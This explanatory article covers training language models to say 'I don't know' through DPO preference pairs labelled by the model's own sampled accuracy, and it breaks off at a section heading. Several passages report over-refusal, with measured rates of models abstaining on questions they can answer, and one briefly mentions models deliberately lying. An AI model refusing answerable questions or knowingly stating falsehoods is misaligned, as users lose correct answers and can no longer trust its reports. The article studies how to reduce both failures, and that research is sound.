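# Training language models to admit ignorance with preference pairs built from their own uncertainty

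## What are honesty preference pairs, and why build them from the model's own answers?

Honesty preference pairs are training data meant to teach a large language model to answer a question when it can do so correctly and to say that it does not know when it cannot. Each pair consists of two responses to the same question, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the basic form, one response answers the question and the other admits ignorance, and the labels depend on the model's own record on that question.

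Take a trivia question, the capital of Australia, and put it to one model ten times. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling means drawing each token at random according to those probabilities, so the ten answers can differ. Two outcomes, and the pairs that follow from them, might look like this:

| Ten sampled answers | Label for this model | Chosen response | Rejected response |
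|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" ten times | known question | "Canberra" | "I don't know" |
| "Sydney" six times, "Canberra" three times, "Melbourne" once | unknown question | "I don't know" | "Sydney" |

The labels describe only the model, so even a question with a well-known answer, such as the capital of Australia, may not count as "known." A question is "known" if the model's answers pass a set test, which here is ten right out of ten. A laxer test would have accepted three out of ten. Sampled accuracy is the share of sampled answers that match the reference answer, so computing it requires an answer key even though the answers are the model's own.

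### From pair to training signal

The simplest way to change how a model responds is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce target responses by raising the probability of each token in the target, given the question and the tokens before it. If the target for the second row of the table is "I don't know", SFT makes that response more likely and lowers the probability of "Sydney" only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one. A preference pair also includes the unwanted response.

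Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, learns from such pairs using two copies of the model. The policy is the copy being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually the SFT model that training started from, and is the baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved.

The starting point was reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure engineers fit a separate reward model to people's preferences, then train the policy to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its response $y$ to a question $x$. A penalty holds the policy near the reference model: a number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that strikes the best balance has a known form,

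$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and therefore too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options, the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses belong to the same question, so the $Z$ terms cancel in the subtraction. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning:

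$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number, so the loss is an average over all pairs.
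- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$; $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response.
- $\Delta_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability of a response.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
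- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the penalty has no term of its own in the loss and enters through the reference model.

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both $\Delta_\theta$ terms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of "I don't know" and halves that of "Sydney", with $\beta$ at 0.1, the number inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

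The formula doesn't measure truth or knowledge. If the two labels were swapped, the same loss would train the model to say "Sydney", so any honesty the training instils has to come from the labels. In the original recipe, people label the pairs by comparing two sampled responses and picking the better one. Training on honesty pairs uses the same loss but replaces that human judgement with a count of the model's correct answers.

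### A definition of honesty that a script can check

Papers on language models define honesty in different ways. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two widely accepted requirements: self-knowledge (recognising what one knows and does not know) and self-expression (putting what one knows faithfully into words). The *BeHonest* benchmark (2024) tests whether a model is aware of the limits of its knowledge, avoids deceit and is consistent.

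Training data calls for something narrower. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, supplied a definition that a program can apply. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the response is correct, 0 if it is wrong, and −1 if it is an abstention, meaning a response that admits ignorance instead of answering. Let $k(x)$ be 1 if the question is known to the model and −1 if it is unknown. A response counts as honest when

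$$k(x)\cdot c(x,y)=1,$$

which happens in only two cases, a correct answer to a known question and an abstention on an unknown one. Yang and colleagues used the accuracy of a model's answers to set $k(x)$, because outsiders can observe answers far more easily than knowledge.

Honesty differs from truthfulness, which requires a model to state what is objectively true. In philosophers' belief-based sense, an honest speaker says what it believes and may be mistaken. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the falsehood that Abraham Lincoln was the first president of the United States. If it answers "Lincoln", it faithfully reports what it learned, but the answer is untrue. Under the operational definition, the model should abstain, because none of its sampled answers match the reference answer and the question therefore counts as unknown. A false belief thus gets the same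 label as a gap in knowledge. The six "Sydney" answers in the example above may well reflect a learned mistake rather than a guess. Yang and colleagues accept this simplification for general trivia because they hypothesise that models more often invent wrong answers there than believe them.

Lying is a separate problem, in which a model deliberately departs from what it knows to achieve some goal. Yang and colleagues left it out of their study because they assumed that the models of 2023 seldom gave a wrong answer when they knew the right one, unless special prompts or fine-tuning led them to. A model's success at abstaining is therefore not evidence about whether it deceives.

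Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. Li and colleagues explain that 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence should, on average, be correct. Formally, $P(\hat{y}=y\mid \text{conf}=p)=p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. Abstention reduces this scale to two options, answering or declining, and a model can have one property without the other. For example, a model that attached 30% confidence to every answer and was right 30% of the time would be perfectly calibrated without ever abstaining.

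### The four quadrants

Crossing what the model knows with what it does gives four outcomes:

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | correct answer (wanted) | over-refusal |
| **Unknown question** | wrong answer, often in a confident tone | justified abstention (wanted) |

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the older labels "known knowns", "unknown knowns", "unknown unknowns" and "known unknowns" for these cells, from left to right and top to bottom. They call the share of questions in the two wanted cells the "truthful rate", which corresponds closely to what Yang and colleagues call honesty.

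The preference pair for a known question discourages over-refusal, and the pair for an unknown question discourages wrong answers. Training needs both, since a model that abstained on everything would make no errors but would be useless. The honesty score of Yang and colleagues therefore averages how often the model abstains when it should and how often it answers when it should. A model that always answers gets 50 out of 100, and so would one that always abstains.

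The table simplifies the data, because a model sometimes answers an unknown question correctly. This may not be rare under a ten-out-of-ten test, which counts a question as unknown even if the model gets it right nine times in ten. The formula above gives such an answer no credit, Cheng and colleagues count it as a success, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the case out of its scoring table. These differences make headline rates from different papers hard to compare directly.

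### Labels that belong to one model

A single list of known and unknown questions may be wrong for a given model because, as Li and colleagues note, a model does not retain everything in its training data. A model may also fail on a rephrased question after answering the original correctly. Using one list for every model takes less work, and some benchmarks do this, treating questions drawn from Wikipedia as known because models train on Wikipedia.

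If the list labels a question "unknown" but the model can answer it, the pair trains over-refusal, and if the label is "known" but the model can't answer, the pair rewards a statement the model has no basis for making.

Cheng and colleagues used SFT to test labels computed from another model's answers. Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, reached a truthful rate of 74.75% when fine-tuned on labels from its own answers, 69.0% on labels from a Mistral model's answers, and 61.9% on labels from a Baichuan model's. Over-refusal rose from 19% of all test questions with its own labels to 28% with the Mistral labels and 36% with the Baichuan labels. However, the sets from other models also contained more "unknown" labels, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to that. The drop in truthful rate may come partly from the changed proportions and only partly from wrong labels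 on individual questions.

Earlier evidence points the same way but is weaker. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, compared two models of about equal ability that had trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer itself than which the other could. Training on a model's own record also generalised better than training on the other's, but the effect was small. They raise the possibility that such a predictor learns how hard a question is for models in general. If that were all it learned, labels from another model would work nearly as well as the model's own, but the results suggest that general difficulty explains only much of the predictor's success, not all of it.

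Asking a model whether it knows the answer is another shortcut, but it is unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed ignorance when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. In another case, a model admitted ignorance when asked the question directly, then gave a detailed wrong answer to the version that asked whether it knew. These hand-picked examples don't show how often this happens, but they show why researchers count answers instead of relying on a model's description of itself.

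### What ordinary preference data leaves out

The preference training that chat models already go through is unlikely to teach them to abstain. The standard recipe draws both responses from the SFT model, and if that model hardly ever says "I don't know", nearly every pair compares one answer with another. When one response is an abstention, the person judging the pair sees only two responses, not ten samples, so they cannot tell whether this particular model could have answered. Their preference therefore cannot track the difference between questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

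The evidence for this account is indirect, because it comes from how finished models behave and not from their preference data. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B-chat, which had gone through preference training, on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. It answered 73.7% correctly and scored 0 on their measure of whether it abstained when it should. Cheng and colleagues searched the responses of the 7-billion-parameter version for phrases such as "not sure" and found very few. The 13-billion-parameter model did have some ability to abstain. When the prompt told it that it could decline, its abstention score rose to 33.8, but it also refused 12.5% of the questions it could have answered.

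Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a single adjustment to its sampling temperature, which flattened its probabilities, largely fixed this on three evaluations. The trained model still contained information about its uncertainty, but its ordinary answers didn't reflect it.

Training on more correct answers does not help either. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess, because no example shows it declining. Their argument concerns instruction tuning, a form of SFT, and a result from Yang and colleagues fits it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model to answer every question, using one of its own correct responses as the target for a known question and the reference answer for an unknown one.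 The model was unlikely to know the answers to roughly 25% of the training questions. The fine-tuned model still never abstained on TriviaQA, and its accuracy fell to 87.7% on a separate set of 1,000 questions that the original model had answered perfectly.

### Origins

Labelling questions by how often a model answers them correctly predates DPO. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They trained the model to estimate the probability that it knew the answer, using an added component separate from the one that predicts the next token. On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave a higher probability to a question it could answer than to one it could not about 86% of the time, compared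 with 50% by chance. On a story-completion task outside its training, the figure was 61%.

Two 2023 projects used SFT to move the signal into the text of the response. Zhang and colleagues sampled one answer per question and compared it with the reference answer. They appended "I am sure" to the training example if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't. They also tried a version without reference answers, in which they sampled ten answers per question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and replaced the target response with an apology when too few were correct. Their best variant raised the abstention score on TriviaQA from 0 to 67.7, but over-refusal reached 15.9%.

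In January 2024, Cheng and colleagues combined the two responses into what appear to be the first "I don't know" preference pairs and trained on them with DPO. By April 2026, An and colleagues were treating "abstention fine-tuning" as an established family of methods that included DPO. Their experiments still sorted questions by whether the model answered correctly, now with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen3 models.

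## How well do repeated answers show what a model knows?

Sampled accuracy requires a reference answer for every question. A script can also measure how much the sampled answers agree with one another, which takes much less work because it requires no reference answers. However, the answers can all agree and still be wrong.

### Three measures

Suppose a script samples $K$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ to a question $x$ and groups them by meaning, so that "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" go in the same group. Let $n_m$ be the number of answers in group $m$, and let $y^*$ be the reference answer.

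In this notation, sampled accuracy is

$$\text{acc}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k\text{ matches }y^*]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Agreement is the share of answers in the largest group, whether or not that group is right:

$$\text{agr}(x)=\max_m\frac{n_m}{K}$$

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

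$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_m\frac{n_m}{K}\ln\frac{n_m}{K}$$

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when no two of them do.

Take ten samples in which six answers mean A, three mean B and one means C. Agreement is 0.6. Semantic entropy is $-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)$, or about 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Some papers use base-2 logarithms instead, which would put the same spread at 1.30 bits. Sampled accuracy depends on which answer is right:

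| Measure | Needs a reference answer? | If A is right | If B is right | If none is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled accuracy | yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Agreement | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.90 nats | 0.90 nats | 0.90 nats |

If a question has only one right answer, agreement can never be lower than sampled accuracy, because all the correct answers fall into one group and agreement is the share of answers in the largest group. The two are equal when the most common answer is right. When it is wrong, agreement overstates how often the model is right, so a script that uses the same cut-off for agreement as for accuracy will label too many questions "known".

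Entropy takes account of every group of answers, whereas agreement depends only on the largest. If six of ten answers match, agreement is 0.6 whether the other four match each other or all differ, but entropy is 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

### The error from a small sample

Ten answers are a small sample of what a model might produce. If it answers a question correctly with true probability $p$, the standard error of sampled accuracy is

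$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}},$$

which for $p=0.5$ and $K=10$ is about 0.16. A model that is right half the time will get three or fewer of ten answers right in about 17% of such tests, and seven or more right in another 17%. Two questions that it knows equally well can therefore easily score 0.3 and 0.7. Twenty samples reduce the standard error to 0.11, and halving it takes forty.

The standard error formula is misleading when the observed accuracy is close to 0 or 1. After ten right answers out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 0.74 would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

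Agreement and entropy also have systematic errors. Agreement is measured on whichever group turns out to be largest, so it tends to be too high. With two samples, for example, it cannot fall below 0.5. Entropy tends to be too low, because ten samples can show at most ten meanings. A model that spread its answers evenly over fifty meanings would have an entropy of 3.91 nats, but an estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.30.

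Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, measure agreement without this upward bias. They generate one answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and then calculate the fraction of 20 sampled answers that mean the same thing. In the example above, this fraction would be 0.6 if the greedy answer was A and 0.3 if it was B.

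They also tested how much extra samples help, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.68 with two samples, 0.71 with five, 0.73 with ten and 0.74 with twenty. Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) saw a similar levelling off with *UALIGN*, a method that trains a model with both sampled accuracy and semantic entropy. When they compared one, four, seven and ten samples per question, the improvement in the trained models slowed towards ten.

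Noise in individual labels matters less when a model trains on many labels. Ni and colleagues trained a model to predict agreement on more than 560,000 questions, and it did about as well with labels from two samples per question (0.707) as with labels from twenty (0.712). However, it was predicting a number between 0 and 1, so random errors in the targets could largely cancel out. Preference pairs need a yes-or-no label, and a question near the knowledge threshold can get the wrong one by chance.

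### Temperature, prompts and matching

The estimate also depends on how the script draws and compares the answers. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, sampling at temperature $T$ draws that token with a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and greedy decoding is the limit as $T$ approaches zero.

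Suppose the answers A, B and C are single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0.2, they are 0.97, 0.03 and practically zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 therefore reduces expected sampled accuracy from 0.3 to 0.03 if B is right, and raises it from 0.6 to 0.97 if A is right, although the model hasn't changed. Because a low temperature pushes sampled accuracy towards 0 or 1, the same question can count as known at one setting and unknown at another. Ni and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while Xue and colleagues sampled at 0.2.

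At such a low temperature, ten samples from the same prompt would often be nearly identical. Xue and colleagues varied the prompt instead, placing a different worked example before the question each time. This makes the estimate less dependent on one context, but it doesn't test whether the model can still answer a rephrased question.

Checking answers against a reference can also introduce errors. Exact matching rejects "Shakespeare" if the reference answer is "William Shakespeare", which can lead to a false "unknown" label. Xue and colleagues found that exact matching often misjudged correct answers with slight differences, so they accepted an answer if either it or the reference answer contained the other. But this rule also accepts "Sydney or Canberra" when the reference answer is "Canberra", which can lead to a false "known" label.

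Measuring agreement or entropy requires comparing the sampled answers with one another. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, use a common procedure based on a separate model trained to judge whether one statement implies another. Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other. The procedure compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

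Comparing the meanings of answers usually works better than comparing their words. Ni and colleagues tried both, using a 32-billion-parameter model to judge whether answers meant the same and a separate score based on shared words. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, agreement by meaning had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.75 for shared words. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement by meaning had an AUROC of only 0.55, close to guessing, and shared words did better at 0.68.

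The type of question also affects how well semantic entropy predicts errors. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers per question at temperature 1 from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy predicted errors fairly well on TriviaQA, with an average AUROC of 0.804, but less well (0.663) on open-ended questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that relies more on reasoning.

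### The same wrong answer every time

The most serious failure occurs when a model repeats one mistake. If all ten answers are A and A is wrong, agreement is 1, entropy is 0 and sampled accuracy is 0. A script with the reference answer correctly labels the question unknown, but one that relies on agreement labels it known and builds a preference pair that rewards the mistake. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the eleventh answer will probably be A as well. Zhang and colleagues' version of R-Tuning without reference answers has this weakness, because it marks the questions with the most varied answers as unsure.

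Li, Dai and Li measured how often this happens with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They drew ten answers per question. For about 12% of the questions the model got wrong, all ten answers were identical. This figure comes from one model and one dataset, and it may understate the problem even there, since ten wrong answers with the same meaning but different wording would also have an entropy of zero.

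Their remedy was to train models to vary their wording. In the SFT version, each question came with several phrasings of the correct answer. In the DPO version, the chosen response was a list of different phrasings of the correct answer, and the rejected response was a repetitive list. After this training, a model that knows the answer should rephrase it, while one that doesn't should switch to different answers. On SQuAD, the AUROC of semantic entropy for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.705 to 0.749 with SFT and 0.759 with DPO.

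Diversity accounts for only part of the improvement. Ordinary SFT, with one answer per question, already reached 0.720 on SQuAD, and on NQ-Open it scored higher than the diverse version (0.745 to 0.711). For a Mistral model on SQuAD, diverse DPO slightly lowered the score, from 0.708 to 0.698.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower class of mistakes, which it called "confident errors". These are wrong greedy answers whose tokens have an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 0.95, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. The study tested five pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and its chat version. The 22,267 test questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and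 confirmed 493, so faulty matching explains very few of them.

Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,366 such errors and Qwen3-8B made 1,768. (The counts differ between the paper's tables, and another gives 1,630 for the same Mistral model.) By the first count, confident errors were roughly one in ten of the Mistral model's wrong answers and one in eight of Qwen's. Huang and colleagues then took 1,000 confident errors and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures:

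| Temperature | Wrong answer persisted, Mistral | Wrong answer persisted, Qwen3 | Correct answer appeared, Mistral | Correct answer appeared, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

The paper describes the 68.4% as a share of errors in one place and as a share of the new answers in another. It is safer to conclude that the original mistake usually came back than that 68.4% of the errors came back ten times out of ten. The latter is very unlikely because average agreement at that temperature was 74.2%, so agreement on the remaining questions would have to be about 18%, with almost every answer different. At temperature 1, the original mistake came back less often, but mostly because other wrong answers replaced it.

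Huang and colleagues tested whether agreement could expose these mistakes by comparing 500 confident errors with 500 confident correct answers from each model. Agreement separated them with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, barely better than guessing. Much of this is due to the selection, because every answer in the comparison had a probability of at least 0.95, so agreement could vary little. Over all questions, the measures do much better on chat models, as the results on TriviaQA show. The near-chance figures also need confirmation, because the paper reports an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.981 for Mistral and 1.000 for Qwen on the same test, which would mean almost perfect separation.

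Honesty training usually starts from chat models, which make far more confident errors than base models. The base version of Mistral-7B made 97 confident errors on the same questions. Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a series of models built on Llama-3.1-8B with a public version from each training stage. The base model made 63 confident errors, and the number rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The DPO stage used general preference data rather than honesty pairs, so the increase doesn't show what pairs that reward abstention would do. Prompt format accounts for part of the difference between base and chat models. When the Mistral chat model received questions without its usual chat formatting, its errors fell from 1,630 to 864, still well above the 63 for the base model in that comparison.

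When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the repetition doesn't show whether it has learned the right one. For each confident error, Huang and colleagues checked how highly the model ranked the first token of the correct answer. In the Mistral model, that token was among the top five candidates for 46% of the errors on TriviaQA, but for only 21% on PopQA, where its median rank was 42. The right answer was often close behind the wrong one on well-known subjects, but on obscure subjects there was often little sign that the model had learned it.

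The model's internal state holds some information that its answers do not show. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a Mistral model that had undergone ten passes of DPO, using 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident errors. The classifier distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.786 at layer 24, but the researchers had to know which answers were right to train it.

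### Adding a few checked answers

Agreement between repeated answers is easy to measure but unreliable, while checked answers take more effort to collect. One solution is to use many agreement labels and correct them with a small number of checked answers. Ni and colleagues do this with EliCal ("Elicitation-Then-Calibration"), which trains a model to estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to answer correctly.

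They leave the model's original weights unchanged and add a small set of trainable weights, together with an output that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question into a confidence score $\hat{c}$. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and a target $c$, averaged over $N$ questions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{c}(x_i)-c_i\big)^2$$

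The elicitation stage uses agreement as the training target, computed from 20 samples for each of about 560,000 questions from five datasets. The calibration stage continues training on 1,000 questions, with sampled accuracy as the target. Only these 1,000 questions need reference answers. The method still takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate more than 11 million answers in the elicitation stage and a judge model has to compare each one with the greedy answer.

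The table gives AUROC for two chat models. The averages cover the five datasets from which the training questions came.

| Source of the confidence score | Questions with checked answers | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Llama3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Elicitation stage only | 0 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
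| Calibration stage only | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| EliCal (both stages) | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| EliCal with every answer checked | about 560,000 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A model trained only on agreement does poorly where agreement does poorly, scoring near 0.55 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The checked answers help most there, raising the score from 0.54 to 0.82. On TriviaQA, where agreement already works well, EliCal does slightly worse than drawing 20 samples, although it needs no sampling after training. The gain is smaller for Llama3-8B, whose average score rises only about two points over agreement and whose TriviaQA score falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

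AUROC measures only how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so Ni and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.16 with agreement and 0.05 with EliCal. Calibration matters for preference pairs because a threshold of, say, 0.5 marks the point where the model is right half the time only if the scores are well calibrated.

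Ni and colleagues used the test questions from the same five datasets to choose which saved version of each trained model to report, so the figures in the table may be somewhat too high. On five other datasets, which provide a cleaner test, EliCal averaged 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.70 for agreement and 0.77 for training on 1,000 checked answers alone. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which look quite different from the training questions, EliCal scored higher than training on correctness alone even when both had all 560,000 checked answers.

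Ni and colleagues did not use EliCal's confidence score to build preference pairs. The score could replace sampled accuracy as the basis for labeling questions, but no one has tested whether the resulting pairs would train a more honest model. The averages that Ni and colleagues report also combine all kinds of errors, so they don't show how many of the mistakes that a model repeats every time would receive a low score.

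## Where is the line between known and unknown drawn?

The knowledge threshold is the lowest sampled accuracy at which a question counts as known. Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and, by default, required all ten to be correct, while Xue and colleagues also sampled ten but required only one to be correct.

### Two opposite rules

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and its ten answers are independent. The question is labeled "known" with probability $p^{10}$ under the all-correct rule and $1-(1-p)^{10}$ under the any-correct rule. The table gives these probabilities, along with the probability under a rule that requires at least five correct answers.

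| True accuracy | All ten correct | At least five correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.2% | 65% |
| 0.3 | almost 0 | 15% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 35% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The all-correct rule draws the line at a true accuracy of roughly 0.93 and the any-correct rule at roughly 0.07, since a question at that accuracy has a 50% chance of passing. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time fails the all-correct rule about two-thirds of the time, and one that it gets right 10% of the time passes the any-correct rule equally often.

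Sampling more answers per question makes the all-correct rule stricter and the any-correct rule looser. With twenty answers, a question with a true accuracy of 0.9 passes the all-correct rule only 12% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 0.1 passes the any-correct rule 88% of the time. A rule based on a fixed share, such as at least half the answers being correct, becomes more precise with more answers.

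A single misjudged answer can also decide the label. If a script wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random, a question the model always answers correctly passes the all-correct rule only 60% of the time. If the script wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, a question the model never answers correctly passes the any-correct rule 18% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% between their matching method and human judges on TriviaQA, so errors of this size are plausible. However, they probably cluster on particular questions.

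Xue and colleagues' sampling also differs from this arithmetic because they varied the prompt between samples. If one worked example always led the model to the right answer and the other nine never did, the average accuracy would be 0.1, but the question would pass the any-correct rule every time instead of 65% of the time. They also used a temperature of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for Cheng and colleagues, which makes the any-correct rule stricter than it looks. If the lower temperature cuts the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.03, the question's chance of passing falls from 97% to 26%.

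The choice of rule affects a large share of questions. Xue and colleagues measured the sampled accuracy of Llama-3-8B on 9,960 TriviaQA questions before training. Accuracy was at least 0.25 but below 0.75 on 3,295 of them, about a third. The all-correct rule would label all of these unknown, while the any-correct rule would label them known.

The two rules suit different aims. Xue and colleagues wanted to draw out facts that a model has learned but is unsure of. In their example, the correct answer, "The U.S.", accounts for 40% of the samples and the wrong answers are scattered. Teaching the model to abstain here would discard something it partly knows. The any-correct rule tests whether the model can produce the right answer at all, and the all-correct rule tests whether it does so reliably. However, the any-correct rule also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that picks at random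 among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

### The cost implied by a threshold

A threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an abstention costs 1 and a wrong answer costs $r$. Answering a question with accuracy $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)r$, so answering is cheaper than abstaining when

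$$p>1-\frac{1}{r}.$$

The right threshold is therefore $t=1-1/r$, so choosing a threshold implies $r=1/(1-t)$. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a wrong answer is twice as bad as an abstention, and a threshold of 0.9 implies that it is ten times as bad.

The all-correct rule nominally sets a threshold of 1, which implies that a wrong answer is infinitely worse than an abstention. But with only ten samples, many questions with a true accuracy below 1 also pass, so the rule behaves more like a threshold of 0.93, which implies that a wrong answer is about 15 times as bad as an abstention. The any-correct rule, whose threshold is near 0.07, implies that a wrong answer is only about 7% worse than an abstention. That would be hard to defend for a system that gives medical advice, though it may suit a quiz game.

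This calculation assumes that users receive a randomly sampled answer. Under greedy decoding, a model with a sampled accuracy of 0.6 on a question may always answer it correctly, and one with a sampled accuracy of 0.3 may never do so. A threshold near 0.5 then separates right answers from wrong ones better than the formula suggests, whatever the penalties.

Cheng and colleagues describe a high threshold as a conservative strategy and a low one as an aggressive strategy, but they don't quantify the drawbacks of either. They also used SFT to train one model on the combined data from ten thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, plus a set in which every response was an abstention. An instruction before each question gave a confidence level equal to 1.1 minus the threshold. A user can then set the level to 0.1 for cautious behaviour or 1.0 for bolder behaviour without retraining the model.

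A stricter threshold always produces at least as many abstention labels, because any question that passes a strict test also passes a looser one. Under the all-correct rule, 55% of TriviaQA test questions and 75% of those from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries, were unknown to Llama-2-7b-chat. Models trained on stricter labels abstain more often, partly because their training data contain more abstentions.

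To test the effect of proportions separately, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share labelled known. As that share rose, the trained models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, but weaker on NQ and on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. A designer can control these proportions without changing the threshold by drawing a fixed number of questions from each group.

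### Similar questions with opposite labels

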